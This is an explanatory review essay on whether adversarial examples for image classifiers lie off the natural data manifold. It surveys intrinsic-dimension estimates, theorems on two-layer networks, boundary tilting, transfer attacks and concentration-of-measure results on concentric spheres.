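# Whether adversarial examples lie off the natural data manifold

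## What it means for an adversarial example to lie off the data manifold

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, without changing its true label, so that a trained model misclassifies it. Most research concerns neural networks that classify images. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) produced the first examples for deep networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took photographs that the image classifier AlexNet labelled correctly and computed a faint pattern of pixel changes to add to each. The altered photographs looked the same to a person, but AlexNet labelled every one shown in the paper an ostrich. The average distortion over 64 images was about 0.0065, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1.

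Vulnerability to adversarial examples has persisted through more than a decade of attempted fixes, and Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) still treat it as unsolved in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. Researchers disagree about why it exists. One geometric explanation is that natural images occupy only a thin surface, the data manifold, within the space of all possible pixel arrangements, and an attack works by pushing an image off that surface.

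A perturbation budget sets the largest change the attacker may make. An L2 budget limits the length of the perturbation, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values. An L-infinity budget limits the change to any single pixel value. For CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, the usual L-infinity budget is 8/255, or eight steps on the 256-level scale of a digital image. A perturbation that changes every pixel value by 8/255 has an L2 length of about 1.74.

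The standard attack is projected gradient descent. It computes how the network's error changes with each pixel value, takes a small step that increases the error, moves the result back inside the budget if it is outside, and repeats. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) argued that it is the "ultimate" attack among those that use only gradients.

### The manifold and the directions that leave it

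A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so it is a point in a space with an ambient dimension of 3,072, the number of coordinates. Almost no point in the space looks like a photograph. According to the manifold hypothesis, the points that do look like photographs lie on or near a surface with far fewer dimensions. The intrinsic dimension of the surface is the number of independent directions in which one can move while staying on it.

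Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, estimated the dimension of image datasets from distances between neighbouring images. Doubling the search radius around a point doubles the number of neighbours if the data lie along a curve and quadruples it if they lie on a sheet, so the dimension can be estimated from how fast the number grows. They obtained 13 to 26 for CIFAR-10, depending on how many neighbours they used, and 26 to 43 for ImageNet, whose images have 150,528 coordinates. As a check, they ran the estimator on images from a generative model with ten free inputs, and the estimates settled near ten.

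The manifold hypothesis is an idealisation. Pope and colleagues call it controversial and concede that nobody can be sure a real dataset samples a manifold. Salvatore and colleagues estimate that single CIFAR-10 classes have about 20 dimensions, but they used an estimator that Pope and colleagues had found unreliable on some images, so 20 is only a reasonable working figure.

Codimension is the number of directions that lead off the manifold. It equals the ambient dimension minus the intrinsic dimension, here 3,072 − 20 = 3,052. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) centres its analysis on codimension. To resist every perturbation up to size ε, a classifier must be correct throughout a tube of radius ε around the manifold, which has the full ambient dimension even if the manifold's own dimension is low.

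Close to any one image, a smooth manifold is nearly flat, so a small perturbation δ splits into a tangential part, which runs along the manifold, and a normal part, which is perpendicular to it. By Pythagoras, ‖δ‖² = ‖δ_tangential‖² + ‖δ_normal‖². A uniform brightening of a photograph would be largely tangential, since the result is still a natural image, while pixel-by-pixel speckle would be largely normal. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel, 2021) makes this split on real images with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image to a short code and rebuilds it. The rebuilt images form an approximate manifold, and its flat approximation at a given image gives the tangential directions.

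### From pockets to manifolds

In the first explanation, published in 2013, Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples sit in low-probability "pockets" that random sampling around an image would hardly ever hit. They did not describe the examples as leaving a manifold. They compared them to the rational numbers, which take up a negligible share of the number line but lie arbitrarily close to every point on it. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) pointed out that this analogy doesn't explain why training would produce such a strange decision rule. The only reason given in the 2013 paper was the high non-linearity of deep networks.

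Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, instead blamed excessive linearity. Suppose a classifier multiplies each of n input values by a weight and adds up the results. If the weights have average size m and an attacker shifts every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the total changes by εmn. This change grows with the number of inputs, even though no single input changes by more than ε. They used the same reasoning to derive the fast gradient sign method, a one-step attack that shifts each pixel by ε in whichever direction raises the error. When they moved away from an image in that direction, the wrong label persisted over a wide range of ε, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that adversarial examples occupy tiny pockets. They also remarked that correct classifications occur only "on a thin manifold" where the data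 lie.

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell developed a similar idea into an explanation, in which a network learns a boundary that classifies the manifold well but misclassifies many points near it, and high codimension means there are many directions in which to find those points. In the same year, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, called the off-manifold view widely accepted, though by their count only one earlier paper had given experimental evidence for it. Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples*, trace the assumption back to the 2013 paper. That seems to give the paper too much credit, because the pockets it described were in "the manifold represented by the network", which is not the same as the surface on which natural data lie.

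### Location, cause and detection

The phrase "adversarial examples are off-manifold" can mean at least three things. The location claim is that the adversarial examples found by ordinary attacks lie off the manifold. The causal claim is that they fool the network because they lie off it. The detection claim is that distance from the manifold separates attacked inputs from clean ones, so a monitor could flag attacks.

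An adversarial example can lie off the manifold without being misclassified for that reason. Suppose a perturbation has a large normal part and a small tangential part, and the classifier is insensitive to the normal part. The perturbed image is off the manifold, but the tangential part causes the error, which would remain if the normal part were removed. Measuring where adversarial examples lie cannot rule this out. One has to apply the two parts separately and see which of them changes the label.

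The causal claim can likewise hold without detection. Sensor noise and compression scatter real photographs around the manifold rather than exactly on it. If clean images stray by up to 1.0 in L2 length and a displacement of 0.5 perpendicular to the manifold is enough to cause an error, the displacement is the cause, but a distance test still misses it. *GeoDetect* (2026), a detection method for models that link images with text, requires clean inputs to lie within a distance α of the manifold and attacked inputs to lie at least a distance γ from it, with γ greater than α. The location claim requires only that attacked inputs lie at some distance from the manifold, whereas detection requires a gap between α and γ large enough to remain despite errors in estimating the manifold.

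A detector could also succeed even if the causal claim is false, by picking up a displacement perpendicular to the manifold that accompanies the attack but contributes nothing to it.

### Random noise leaves the manifold too

Any measurement of how far adversarial perturbations point off the manifold needs a comparison with random perturbations. In a 3,072-dimensional space with a 20-dimensional manifold, perpendicular axes can be chosen so that 20 of them run along the manifold. A random direction has on average 1/3,072 of its squared length along each axis, so 20/3,072, or 0.65 per cent, is tangential to the manifold and the other 99.35 per cent is normal to it. With the highest estimate for ImageNet, 43 dimensions out of 150,528, the tangential share falls to about 0.03 per cent.

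Random noise is therefore almost purely off-manifold. Shamir and colleagues make this point in an appendix, and Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) observe in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* that a randomly perturbed point will in general fall outside the region where data occur. Yet random noise of the size attackers use rarely causes misclassification. Szegedy and colleagues tested this on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Adversarially chosen perturbations with average distortions of 0.058 and 0.065 reduced the accuracy of two small networks with hidden layers to zero on the training images. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, larger than either distortion, caused no errors. At 0.3, it caused errors on at most 5 per cent of images.

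Linearity explains the gap. Random shifts are as likely to oppose a weight as to agree with it, so most of their effect cancels. If every weight has size m, n random shifts of size ε move the total by roughly εm√n, while shifts that all agree with their weights move it by εmn. The ratio is √n, about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that a similar ratio also holds for non-linear classifiers if the decision boundary does not curve too sharply. To change the label, random noise must be about √d times as long as the smallest adversarial perturbation, where d is the ambient dimension.

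Leaving the manifold therefore cannot by itself explain a misclassification, because noise moves an input just as far off the manifold without causing one. A workable causal claim must be about direction, namely that the network is extremely sensitive to changes along some of the 3,052 directions off the manifold and that training did nothing to prevent this.

Retraining also hints that unfamiliarity with off-manifold points is not the whole problem. If it were, training a network on noisy images should make it resist attack. Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on MNIST as a control. A network without special training misclassified 89.4 per cent of fast-gradient-sign examples, and networks trained with two kinds of random noise misclassified 86.2 and 90.4 per cent. Training on adversarial examples reduced this to 17.9 per cent. Shamir and colleagues expect noise training to help somewhat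 as adversarial training does, because noise is also mostly normal to the manifold, but it hardly helped in this experiment.

Given this baseline, finding that 99 per cent of an adversarial perturbation's squared length is normal to the manifold would not support the off-manifold account, because a random perturbation would have about the same normal share, or a slightly larger one. The 2016 theorem also covers an attacker who can search for the worst perturbation only within a random subspace of m dimensions. This attacker needs a perturbation about √(d/m) times as long as an unrestricted attacker does, a factor of about 12 for m = 20 and d = 3,072. That figure is only a rough guide to attacks confined to the manifold, because the tangential directions at a photograph are not a random subspace and the theorem's constants are loose for so small an m. Still, an attacker who must stay on the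 manifold would probably have to make larger changes even if the network's decisions had nothing to do with the manifold.

### Four senses of "off"

Authors also differ in what they mean by "off the manifold". In the strictest sense, an input is off the manifold if it lies outside the support of the data, where natural inputs have zero probability. Stutz and colleagues illustrate this with handwritten characters, in which certain background pixels never vary, so changing even one of them produces an image with zero probability. By this definition, faint noise in one of those pixels puts an image off the manifold just as much as scrambling the whole image does.

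In a looser sense, an adversarial example is off the manifold if it has low density, usually measured as the probability that a generative model assigns to it. Density is a matter of degree, and it can be low because an input is rare as well as because it is impossible. A genuine but unusual photograph can therefore have low density and still lie on the manifold.

Others measure the L2 distance from the example to its projection, the nearest point on the manifold, and can compare that distance with the size of the perturbation. The measurement's accuracy depends on how well the manifold is approximated, whether by a known image generator, a learned autoencoder or a flat patch fitted through neighbouring images.

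The fourth sense concerns activation space, the space of values taken by the units of one hidden layer. An input is off-manifold in this sense if it produces an unusual hidden state. *GeoDetect* uses the phrase this way and reports that attacked images have more of their energy in directions that clean images rarely use. An image with off-manifold pixels may still produce an ordinary hidden state, since a layer can cancel a change as well as amplify it, so hidden states need to be measured separately.

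### Adversarial examples on the manifold

If some adversarial examples lie on the manifold, an input doesn't have to leave it to fool a network. Counting such examples requires a definition, and the usual one comes from Stutz and colleagues, who also ran experiments with a fully known manifold. Let x be an input with label y, f the classifier, and p the true distribution of data and labels. A perturbed version x̃ is an on-manifold adversarial example if f(x̃) ≠ y while p(y | x̃) > p(y′ | x̃) for every other label y′. This means the classifier is wrong even though the original label is still the most probable one. The definition implicitly requires x̃ to lie within the support of the data distribution, because label probabilities are undefined where data never occur.

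The clause about the label matters more here than for ordinary attacks. A tiny pixel budget more or less guarantees that a 5 remains a 5, but movement along the manifold does not, since the manifold of handwritten digits also contains sixes and moving far enough along it can turn a 5 into a 6. Classifying the result as a 6 is then correct. Without a check on the label, it would count as an error, and even a perfect classifier would look vulnerable. Stutz and colleagues raise this objection to a well-known theoretical argument that accuracy and robustness must conflict, because the adversary in that argument may change the true label.

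In practice nobody knows p for natural images, so researchers usually train a separate generative model for each class, or one that takes the class as an input, and search its latent variables, the short code from which it builds an image. A model trained on fives should produce only fives, but it is still an approximation. Stutz and colleagues admit that some of their generated letters, including a misshapen "A", do not strictly belong to the true manifold. Xiao and colleagues note that a small change in the latent code can cause a large change in pixels. The resulting image may exceed any ordinary L2 or L-infinity limit, which makes it hard to compare the success rates of latent-space and pixel attacks directly.

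## Theorems that place the weakness in directions the data never vary in

Off-manifold directions can explain adversarial examples only if the network is highly sensitive to some of them. One possible source of this sensitivity is the network's random initial weights. Training changes weights only in response to data, so it may not change how the network responds to directions in which the data never vary.

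### Weights that training never reaches

Consider a network with one hidden layer, N(x) = Σ uᵢ σ(wᵢ · x). Hidden unit i multiplies the input by a weight vector wᵢ, the ReLU function σ replaces a negative result with zero, and uᵢ is the unit's weight in the output. The sign of N(x) is the predicted label. Training reduces a loss L(yN(x)), which is small when the output is large and has the same sign as the true label y. For one training example, the gradient of the loss with respect to wᵢ is

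L′(yN(x)) · y · uᵢ · σ′(wᵢ · x) · x

Everything before the final x is a single number, so each step of gradient descent adds some multiple of a training input to wᵢ. If all the training inputs lie in a flat subspace, all the updates do too, and the part of wᵢ perpendicular to the subspace keeps its random starting value. Test accuracy can't be used to detect this leftover part, because its dot product with any natural input is zero.

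A linear classifier with 1,001 inputs shows how large the effect can be. The data vary only in the first coordinate, which has weight 1. The other 1,000 coordinates are always zero, and their weights remain at 0.1. A data point with a first coordinate of 1 has an output of 1, and its label changes when the output reaches zero. An attacker who moves along the data line must therefore move the point by 1. The weight vector has length √(1 + 1,000 × 0.01) = √11, so the shortest L2 shift to the boundary is 1/√11, or about 0.30, and 10/11 of its squared length is off the data line. Under an L-infinity budget, the attacker can reach the boundary by lowering every coordinate by 1/101, because the weights add up to 101.

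Random noise has 99.9 per cent of its squared length off the line, compared with 91 per cent for the attack. But noise would typically need a length of about 9.5 to change the output by 1, while the attack needs only 0.30. The attack can be this short because its normal part lines up with the stuck weights, and that part produces 10/11 of the change in output. The causal claim is true here, even though the attack is slightly less off-manifold than noise.

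Weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small factor at each step, removes much of the problem. Training on the data restores the first weight, but nothing opposes the decay of the others. If they fall to 0.01, the shortest L2 shift rises to 0.95, and only 9 per cent of its squared length is off the line. The L-infinity shift rises only to 1/11, far below the shift of 1 needed along the data, because the effects of a thousand small weights add up. With a step size of 0.1 and a decay coefficient of 0.0005, the tenfold reduction takes about 46,000 steps. Starting with weights ten times smaller gives the stuck weights the same reduction immediately.

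### The theorems for two-layer networks

Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, prove that this happens in the network above. Their inputs have d coordinates and lie in a linear subspace with ℓ directions perpendicular to it. The network has m hidden units, whose starting weights are Gaussian with variance 1/d. Training changes only the first layer, and each output weight is plus or minus 1/√m. The theorems hold for any number of training points, arranged in any way within the subspace.

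The first theorem gives a lower bound on the part of the output's gradient with respect to the input that is perpendicular to the subspace. At a point in the subspace where k units are active, meaning that their input is not negative, this part has length at least √(kℓ/2md), with probability at least 1 − e^(−ℓ/16). The proof uses the fact that training doesn't change the perpendicular weights, so they are still independent random vectors. A sum of k of them, divided by √m, has a squared length of about kℓ/md. With half the units active and 3,052 of 3,072 directions perpendicular, as in the working figures for CIFAR-10, the bound is about 0.5. If the output kept changing at that rate, a shift of length 2 would bring an output of 1 to zero. That shift is small compared with an input whose coordinates are all about 1 in size, which has length of about 55.

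The output may not keep changing at that rate, because units switch on and off as the input moves. The second theorem constructs a perturbation that is certain to work under its conditions. To lower a positive output, the input is moved in the direction given by the sum of the perpendicular weights of all units with a negative output weight, minus the sum for all units with a positive one. Each unit's perpendicular weight vector has an inner product of about ℓ/d with itself, while its inner product with the rest of the sum arises only by chance and has a size of about √(ℓm)/d. If ℓ is sufficiently larger than m, the move raises the input to every unit with a negative output weight and does not raise the input to any unit with a positive one. Apart from its sign, the direction is the same for every point in the subspace.

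The constants in this second theorem are too loose for it to describe a real image classifier. It requires ℓ ≥ 32(m − 1) log(m²d), which limits a CIFAR-10 network to eight hidden units if the logarithm is natural. Melamed and colleagues call this condition a technical limitation of the proof. The bound on the perturbation's length is 8√2 · |N(x)| · (m/k′) · √(d/ℓ), where k′ is the number of active units that push against the current label. If k′ is a quarter of m and the output is 1, the bound is 45, not much less than the length of the input. The theorem shows how vulnerability scales in high dimensions, but the gradient bound gives a better idea of how large the vulnerability is at CIFAR-10's dimension.

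They also prove that reducing the variance of the initial weights from 1/d to about 1/d² limits the gradient perpendicular to the data subspace to 1/√d, which would make the required shift comparable in size to the input. An experiment supports this, using three-layer networks trained on points from a 28-dimensional sphere in a 784-dimensional space and on MNIST digits projected onto 32 dimensions. When the first layer started with smaller weights, unrestricted attacks and attacks perpendicular to the subspace needed larger perturbations, but the perturbations needed within the subspace hardly changed. This is good evidence that weights left over from initialization cause the weakness when the data lie exactly in a linear subspace, as the projection guaranteed for MNIST.

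### Sensitivity learned from the data

Haldar, Xing and Song object in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* (2024) that leftover weights stop mattering if training converges. The logistic loss used in these theorems never reaches zero, so the weights that respond to data keep growing while the leftover weights stay the same size. In the limit, each weight vector is proportional to a weighted sum of training inputs and has no part perpendicular to them.

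The objection partly holds even for finite training. In the linear example, the first weight grows roughly as the logarithm of the number of steps, reaching about 14 after a million steps of size 1. If the other weights are still 0.1, the shortest L2 shift is then 0.98, almost as long as the shift along the data. The shortest L-infinity shift is 0.12, so an attacker with an L-infinity budget still has a large advantage.

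Haldar and colleagues propose that the weakness comes instead from weights formed during training. In their model, the data form clusters, each a flat d-dimensional sheet in a D-dimensional space with its own random displacement and a little noise on each point. The converged weights include a part perpendicular to the sheets, built from the displacements and the noise. Because every point in a cluster has the same displacement, this part adds a nearly constant amount to each hidden unit, much like a bias term. An attacker can change that amount by moving an input perpendicular to the sheet. They prove that two-layer ReLU networks trained to convergence correctly label new points from the clusters with probability at least 1 − 2e^(−D/16), while the perturbation needed for an attack shrinks as the gap D − d grows, tending to zero for L-infinity attacks.

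The proof assumes cluster centres of length √d that are nearly perpendicular to one another. The product of the gap and the variance of the displacements must exceed about 2,900 for two clusters, and d must exceed a large multiple of that product. Unless a constant in these conditions is very small, d must be in the tens of thousands, whereas the paper's estimates of d for CIFAR-10 range from 9 to 32. The trend is more informative than the guarantee, as with the second theorem of Melamed and colleagues.

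They infer that images with needlessly high resolution make a network more vulnerable. An earlier experiment suggests otherwise, at least for linear classifiers. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, enlarged MNIST threes and sevens from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels and trained a support vector machine, a linear classifier that seeks a wide margin between the classes. Misclassifying 99 per cent of the digits took an L2 perturbation of 4.6 at the small size and 31 at the large one. That is about 0.16 per pixel (root mean square) in both cases, although the ambient dimension grew fiftyfold. The inference about resolution doesn't follow directly from the theorem, because the theorem assumes that distances between data points stay fixed as the ambient dimension grows, and enlarging images multiplies those distances, here by about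 seven.

### Tilting the boundary

Tanay and Griffin attributed adversarial examples to boundaries that lie close to the data because they tilt along directions in which the data hardly vary. They analysed linear classifiers for two classes and compared them with the one that assigns an image to the class with the nearer average. The weight vector of this reference classifier, b, runs from one class average to the other. They defined the strength of the adversarial examples from the distances between the class averages and their mirror images in the boundary. For any other boundary that passes midway between the averages, they showed that this strength equals the angle between its weight vector and b. As the angle increases, the class averages lie closer to the boundary.

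Now tilt the boundary by rotating its weight vector towards a direction z. If the data have no variance along z, every classification score changes by the same positive factor and no label changes. If the data have variance v_z along z and v along the weight vector's other component, and both are normally distributed, tilting from angle θ₁ to θ₂ relabels a fraction

(1/π) [arctan(√(v_z/v) tan θ₂) − arctan(√(v_z/v) tan θ₁)]

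of the data. With v_z a millionth of v, tilting from 9 to 81 degrees relabels only 0.2 per cent. If z is perpendicular to b and the weight vector lies in the plane of the two, the same tilt brings the class averages more than six times closer to the boundary. Every classifier therefore has a tilted counterpart that is almost as accurate and much easier to attack, provided the data have directions of low variance.

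This proves that bad boundaries exist, but not that training produces them. To examine whether it does, Tanay and Griffin trained support vector machines on the MNIST threes and sevens with seven strengths of regularisation, a penalty on large weights. The angle to b was about 4 degrees with the strongest regularisation and 83 degrees with the weakest, where the classifier had begun to overfit. The overfitted weights favoured directions of low variance but did not tilt into directions of zero variance, since tilting there cannot help to fit the training data. Leftover weights would instead have their largest effect where variance is exactly zero.

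An accident in one of their experiments shows how much even slight variance matters. They rescaled the data to have equal variance along every principal component, a direction found by ordering the data's variation. Rounding errors had left a tiny variance in components that should have had none, and the rescaling magnified it until those components dominated the classifier. The classifier's test error was only 1.5 per cent, but perturbations on the order of 10⁻¹⁸ changed its decisions. Random noise could also change them, so this is an extreme case rather than a typical adversarial weakness.

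Tanay and Griffin suggested that deep networks suffer from a non-linear version of tilting. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) extends this conjecture, suggesting that adversarial training works by removing the tilt. Neither work proves its claim for deep networks.

### How much of the neighbourhood training covers

Earlier theory, such as that of Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, had tied vulnerability to high dimension in general. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell argue from codimension instead, and their argument concerns volume rather than weights. Adversarial training aims to make a network correct in a ball of radius ε around each training point, which covers only part of the tube of radius ε around the manifold. For n training points on a k-dimensional manifold M in d dimensions,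 the balls fill at most this fraction of the tube:

π^(k/2) · Γ((d − k)/2 + 1) / Γ(d/2 + 1) · nε^k / vol(M)

Here Γ is the continuous version of the factorial. The proof divides the total volume of the balls, counted as if none overlapped, by a lower bound on the volume of the tube. That bound comes from placing a (d − k)-dimensional ball perpendicular to the manifold at every point. The manifold can be curved, provided ε is small enough that the tube doesn't intersect itself.

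For a fixed number of training points, the fraction of the tube that the balls cover tends to zero as codimension grows. For a flat two-dimensional sheet, with training points on a grid just dense enough for the balls to cover the sheet, the upper bound on this fraction is π/d, or about 0.1 per cent when d = 3,072. For a flat 20-dimensional manifold with the same kind of grid, the bound is about 10⁻²⁰. Training could therefore guarantee the right answer everywhere on the manifold while leaving almost all of the tube without a guarantee.

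The lack of a guarantee outside the balls does not imply that a real network makes errors there. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell let the learner behave arbitrarily outside the balls, whereas a real network extrapolates in some systematic way. They also analyse a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training point. The inputs closest to a given training point form a cell that stretches far out perpendicular to the manifold, so this classifier is correct well beyond the balls. Let r be the distance from the manifold to the surface midway between the classes. The nearest-neighbour classifier is correct throughout the tube if every point of the manifold has a training point within 2(r − ε), whereas the ball-based guarantee needs one within r − ε. For two parallel flat sheets, the ball-based learner needs at least 2^(k/2) times as many training points, a factor of 1,024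 for k = 20. Whether a classifier makes errors in directions off the manifold therefore depends on the learning method as well as on codimension.

They tested this on two concentric circles of radii 1 and 3 in spaces of increasing dimension. Ordinary networks became steadily easier to attack as codimension rose, while the nearest-neighbour classifier resisted essentially all the attacks computed against those networks. They also measured the angle between each fast-gradient perturbation and the normal directions at the attacked point. The table also gives the share of random directions that would pass the same test, which follows from geometry alone.

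| Codimension | Attack perturbations within 10° of normal | Random directions within 10° of normal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 11% |
| 10 | 97% | 41% |
| 100 | 96% | 92% |
| 500 | 93% | over 99.9% |

In low codimension, the attacks point off the manifold far more often than chance. At codimension 500, the setting that most resembles images, they do so less often than chance, so the alignment that Khoury and Hadfield-Menell emphasise is not evidence for the off-manifold account there. Robustness also falls as codimension rises, which is better evidence for that account.

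On a second dataset of two parallel planes, adversarial training still left errors within the training radius, even with 6,498 points instead of 450. *Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints* (2019) replaces the balls with the nearest-neighbour cells and reports state-of-the-art robustness on MNIST and competitive results on CIFAR-10.

Salvatore and colleagues also attribute vulnerability to dimension, but they count the dimensions of the region that a network confidently assigns to a class. In a toy model, this region is a d-dimensional ellipsoid placed at random in a D-dimensional unit cube. The expected squared distance to it from a random point is about (D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)², where R is the ellipsoid's root-mean-square radius. For D = 3,072, the squared distance falls from about 500 for a low-dimensional ellipsoid to about 50 for a full-dimensional one. Even the smaller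 value corresponds to a distance of about 7, four times the L2 length of the largest perturbation that the usual CIFAR-10 budget allows, so the toy model alone doesn't account for attacks of that size.

### Attacks that transfer between networks

Adversarial examples computed for one network often fool another, which helps distinguish between the explanations. Leftover random weights should produce little transfer, because a second network starts from different random values. In the linear example, suppose a second classifier has the same first weight and 1,000 stuck weights of 0.1 with its own random signs. The shift that takes the first classifier's output from 1 to 0 lowers the second's by only about 0.09, give or take 0.03, and nearly all of the expected change comes from the tangential part. Both networks could share sensitivity learned from the data, through tilting or displaced clusters.

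In *A Theory of Transfer-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Chen and Liu (2023) study how adversarial examples transfer between models, using a classifier that is the product of two functions. The first depends on which of two classes the input is closer to. The second is (ρ − D)/(ρ + D), where D is the input's distance from the manifold and ρ is a fixed radius smaller than the largest perturbation the attacker can make. This second function becomes negative when the input is farther than ρ from the manifold, which flips the predicted label.

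The theorem applies to two classifiers, a source and an accurate target, that share the second function but have learned different versions of the first. At any natural input within the regions the source has learned, every adversarial example for the source also fools the target, even if the source mislabels the original input. This holds because the classes are far enough apart that neither classifier's first function changes sign within the budget. Any flip in the source's label must therefore come from the shared second function, which flips the target's label too.

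Curvature can prevent such attacks. Where the manifold folds back on itself, moving away from one part may bring an input closer to another, so its distance from the manifold never exceeds ρ. Chen and Liu prove that adversarial examples exist at every natural input if ρ is smaller than the radius of a tube around the manifold that doesn't intersect itself. They suggest that transfer attacks have low success rates because this condition can fail.

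The model assumes the off-manifold explanation instead of deriving it from training. It also implies that random noise slightly longer than ρ should flip the label about as reliably as an attack does, because the noise leaves the manifold too. This does not happen in real networks. The result is also weaker when ReLU networks only approximate the two-function classifiers, because a transferred example is then guaranteed only to reduce the target's confidence, not to change its label.

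### Curved manifolds, small variances and deep networks

The theorems of Melamed and colleagues depend on the span of the data, the smallest linear subspace that contains them, rather than on the data's intrinsic dimension. A circle centred on the origin has one intrinsic dimension but spans two. A 20-dimensional manifold that curves enough can span all 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10's space, and then every direction has some training signal. Melamed and colleagues leave curved manifolds as an open problem, so they have proved only a flat case of Shamir and colleagues' dimpled manifold model.

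Real image data are only approximately flat. Melamed and colleagues found that 216 principal components account for 95 per cent of CIFAR-10's variance. The other 2,856 have on average about 250 times less variance each. When a linear model trains on squared error, gradient descent corrects the weight along each component at a rate proportional to its variance, so weights along the low-variance components would take about 250 times as many steps to adjust. They do eventually adjust, so how much of their starting value remains depends on how long training lasts. Low-variance components can also do harm when training does change their weights, by using them to overfit, as in Tanay and Griffin's experiments.

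In a fully connected network of any depth, each training example's gradient for a first-layer unit's weights is a multiple of the input, so training never changes the part of those weights perpendicular to the data. But later layers can amplify or suppress the first layer's output, and the proofs for two-layer networks don't cover that.

The leftover-weight explanation is harder to apply to convolutional networks, a standard design for image classification. Their first layer applies small filters across the image. A 3 × 3 filter on a colour image has 27 weights, and its gradient is a sum of image patches with 27 values each. Patches from photographs vary in all 27 directions, so the filter receives a training signal in every direction, even if the whole images lie in a subspace. Engineers also routinely train these networks with weight decay, which would shrink any leftover weights, yet the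 networks remain vulnerable. Their off-manifold weakness more plausibly comes from sensitivity acquired during training, as in boundary tilting or the cluster model, though the existing proofs cover only linear and two-layer classifiers.

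## Theorems that find errors on the data's own support

A network may also be fragile to changes that keep the input on the manifold. In many high-dimensional distributions, nearly all points lie close to any set of non-negligible probability, a property called concentration of measure. If natural inputs have this property and a classifier gets a small but non-negligible share of them wrong, then almost every natural input lies close to one that the classifier gets wrong.

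### Two concentric spheres

Gilmer and colleagues tested this idea on an artificial dataset with a simple manifold. Each point lies on one of two spheres centred on the origin of a 500-dimensional space, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the network must classify each point by its sphere. A classifier can avoid all errors by checking whether a point's distance from the origin exceeds 1.15.

"Adversarial Spheres" describes a ReLU network with two hidden layers, trained on 50 million random points from two concentric spheres, that classified 20 million new points without an error. The search for errors on the manifold used projected gradient descent, modified to rescale the point to its original length after every step so that it stayed on its own sphere and kept its true label. Starting from random points on the inner sphere, the attack found errors at an average distance of 0.18. By comparison, the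 closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

An attacker who could leave the sphere would need to move only 0.15, less than the 0.18 found here, to change the label given by the ideal classifier, because the surface midway between the spheres is 0.15 from each. The experiment shows that errors can exist on the manifold near typical inputs even when random testing finds none, but it does not show that an unrestricted attack would lead to those errors.

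Two-dimensional slices through the space suggest why testing missed these errors. The network's boundary was close to ideal on a slice along two random directions, but on a slice along two directions found by the attack, the network misclassified the entire circle where the slice met the outer sphere. Slices like the second make up a vanishingly small part of the sphere.

When Gilmer and colleagues repeated the training in 10 to 90 dimensions, the attack eventually stopped finding errors, although a failed search doesn't prove that none exist. In 100 dimensions, it still found errors, at an average distance of about 0.7.

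### A network with a readable boundary

They also trained a "quadratic network", whose single hidden layer squares its values instead of applying a ReLU. After a rotation of the coordinates, its decision boundary is the ellipsoid

α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² = 1

and the network assigns a point to the outer sphere if the sum exceeds 1. On the inner sphere the squares zᵢ² add up to 1, so the sum is a weighted average of the coefficients and can exceed 1 only if at least one coefficient does. On the outer sphere the squares add up to 1.69, so an error requires a coefficient below 1/1.69, or 0.592. The network is therefore perfect exactly when all 500 coefficients lie between 0.592 and 1.

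The network reached a perfect solution when it had an unlimited supply of new training points, but not when it had only a million, though it still made no errors on 20 million test points. For the network trained on a million points, Gilmer and colleagues report 325 wrong coefficients and an estimated error rate of 10⁻²⁰ in the main text, but 394 and 10⁻¹¹ in a figure caption. These may be separate training runs, since each count has its own error rate. Most of the coefficients were wrong in both cases.

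The wrong coefficients cause few errors on average because they cancel out. Suppose half of them are 0.5 and half are 1.1, so that all 500 are wrong. A point on the inner sphere along an axis with coefficient 1.1 gives a sum of 1.1, so it is misclassified. But a random point spreads its length over all the axes, so its sum is near 0.8 on the inner sphere and 1.35 on the outer one, and it is classified correctly in both cases. A normal approximation puts the error rate below 10⁻¹⁷ on each sphere.

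Training can even create such errors. When Gilmer and colleagues started the network from a perfect solution, adversarial examples appeared within 1,000 training steps. Training minimises only the average loss, which kept falling while the worst-case loss rose.

### Why rare errors are close to everything

The theorem behind these results applies to any classifier, whatever its design. If it labels a fraction p of the inner sphere correctly, with p at least a half, the average distance from a random point on that sphere to the nearest error is at most of order

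Φ⁻¹(p)/√n

where n is the number of dimensions of the space and Φ⁻¹(p) is the value below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p. For p = 0.99 it is 2.33.

The proof uses an older result in geometry. Among error sets of a given size, a spherical cap, the piece that a flat cut removes, has the greatest average distance from the rest of the sphere, so the average distance to a cap is an upper limit for any error set of that size. Let x₁ be the coordinate that points towards the cap's centre. The squares of a point's n coordinates add up to 1, so x₁ is typically about 1/√n in size, and in high dimensions it is roughly normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√n. A cap that holds 1 per cent of the sphere therefore begins at about x₁ = 2.33/√n, and a typical point has to move only about that far to reach it.

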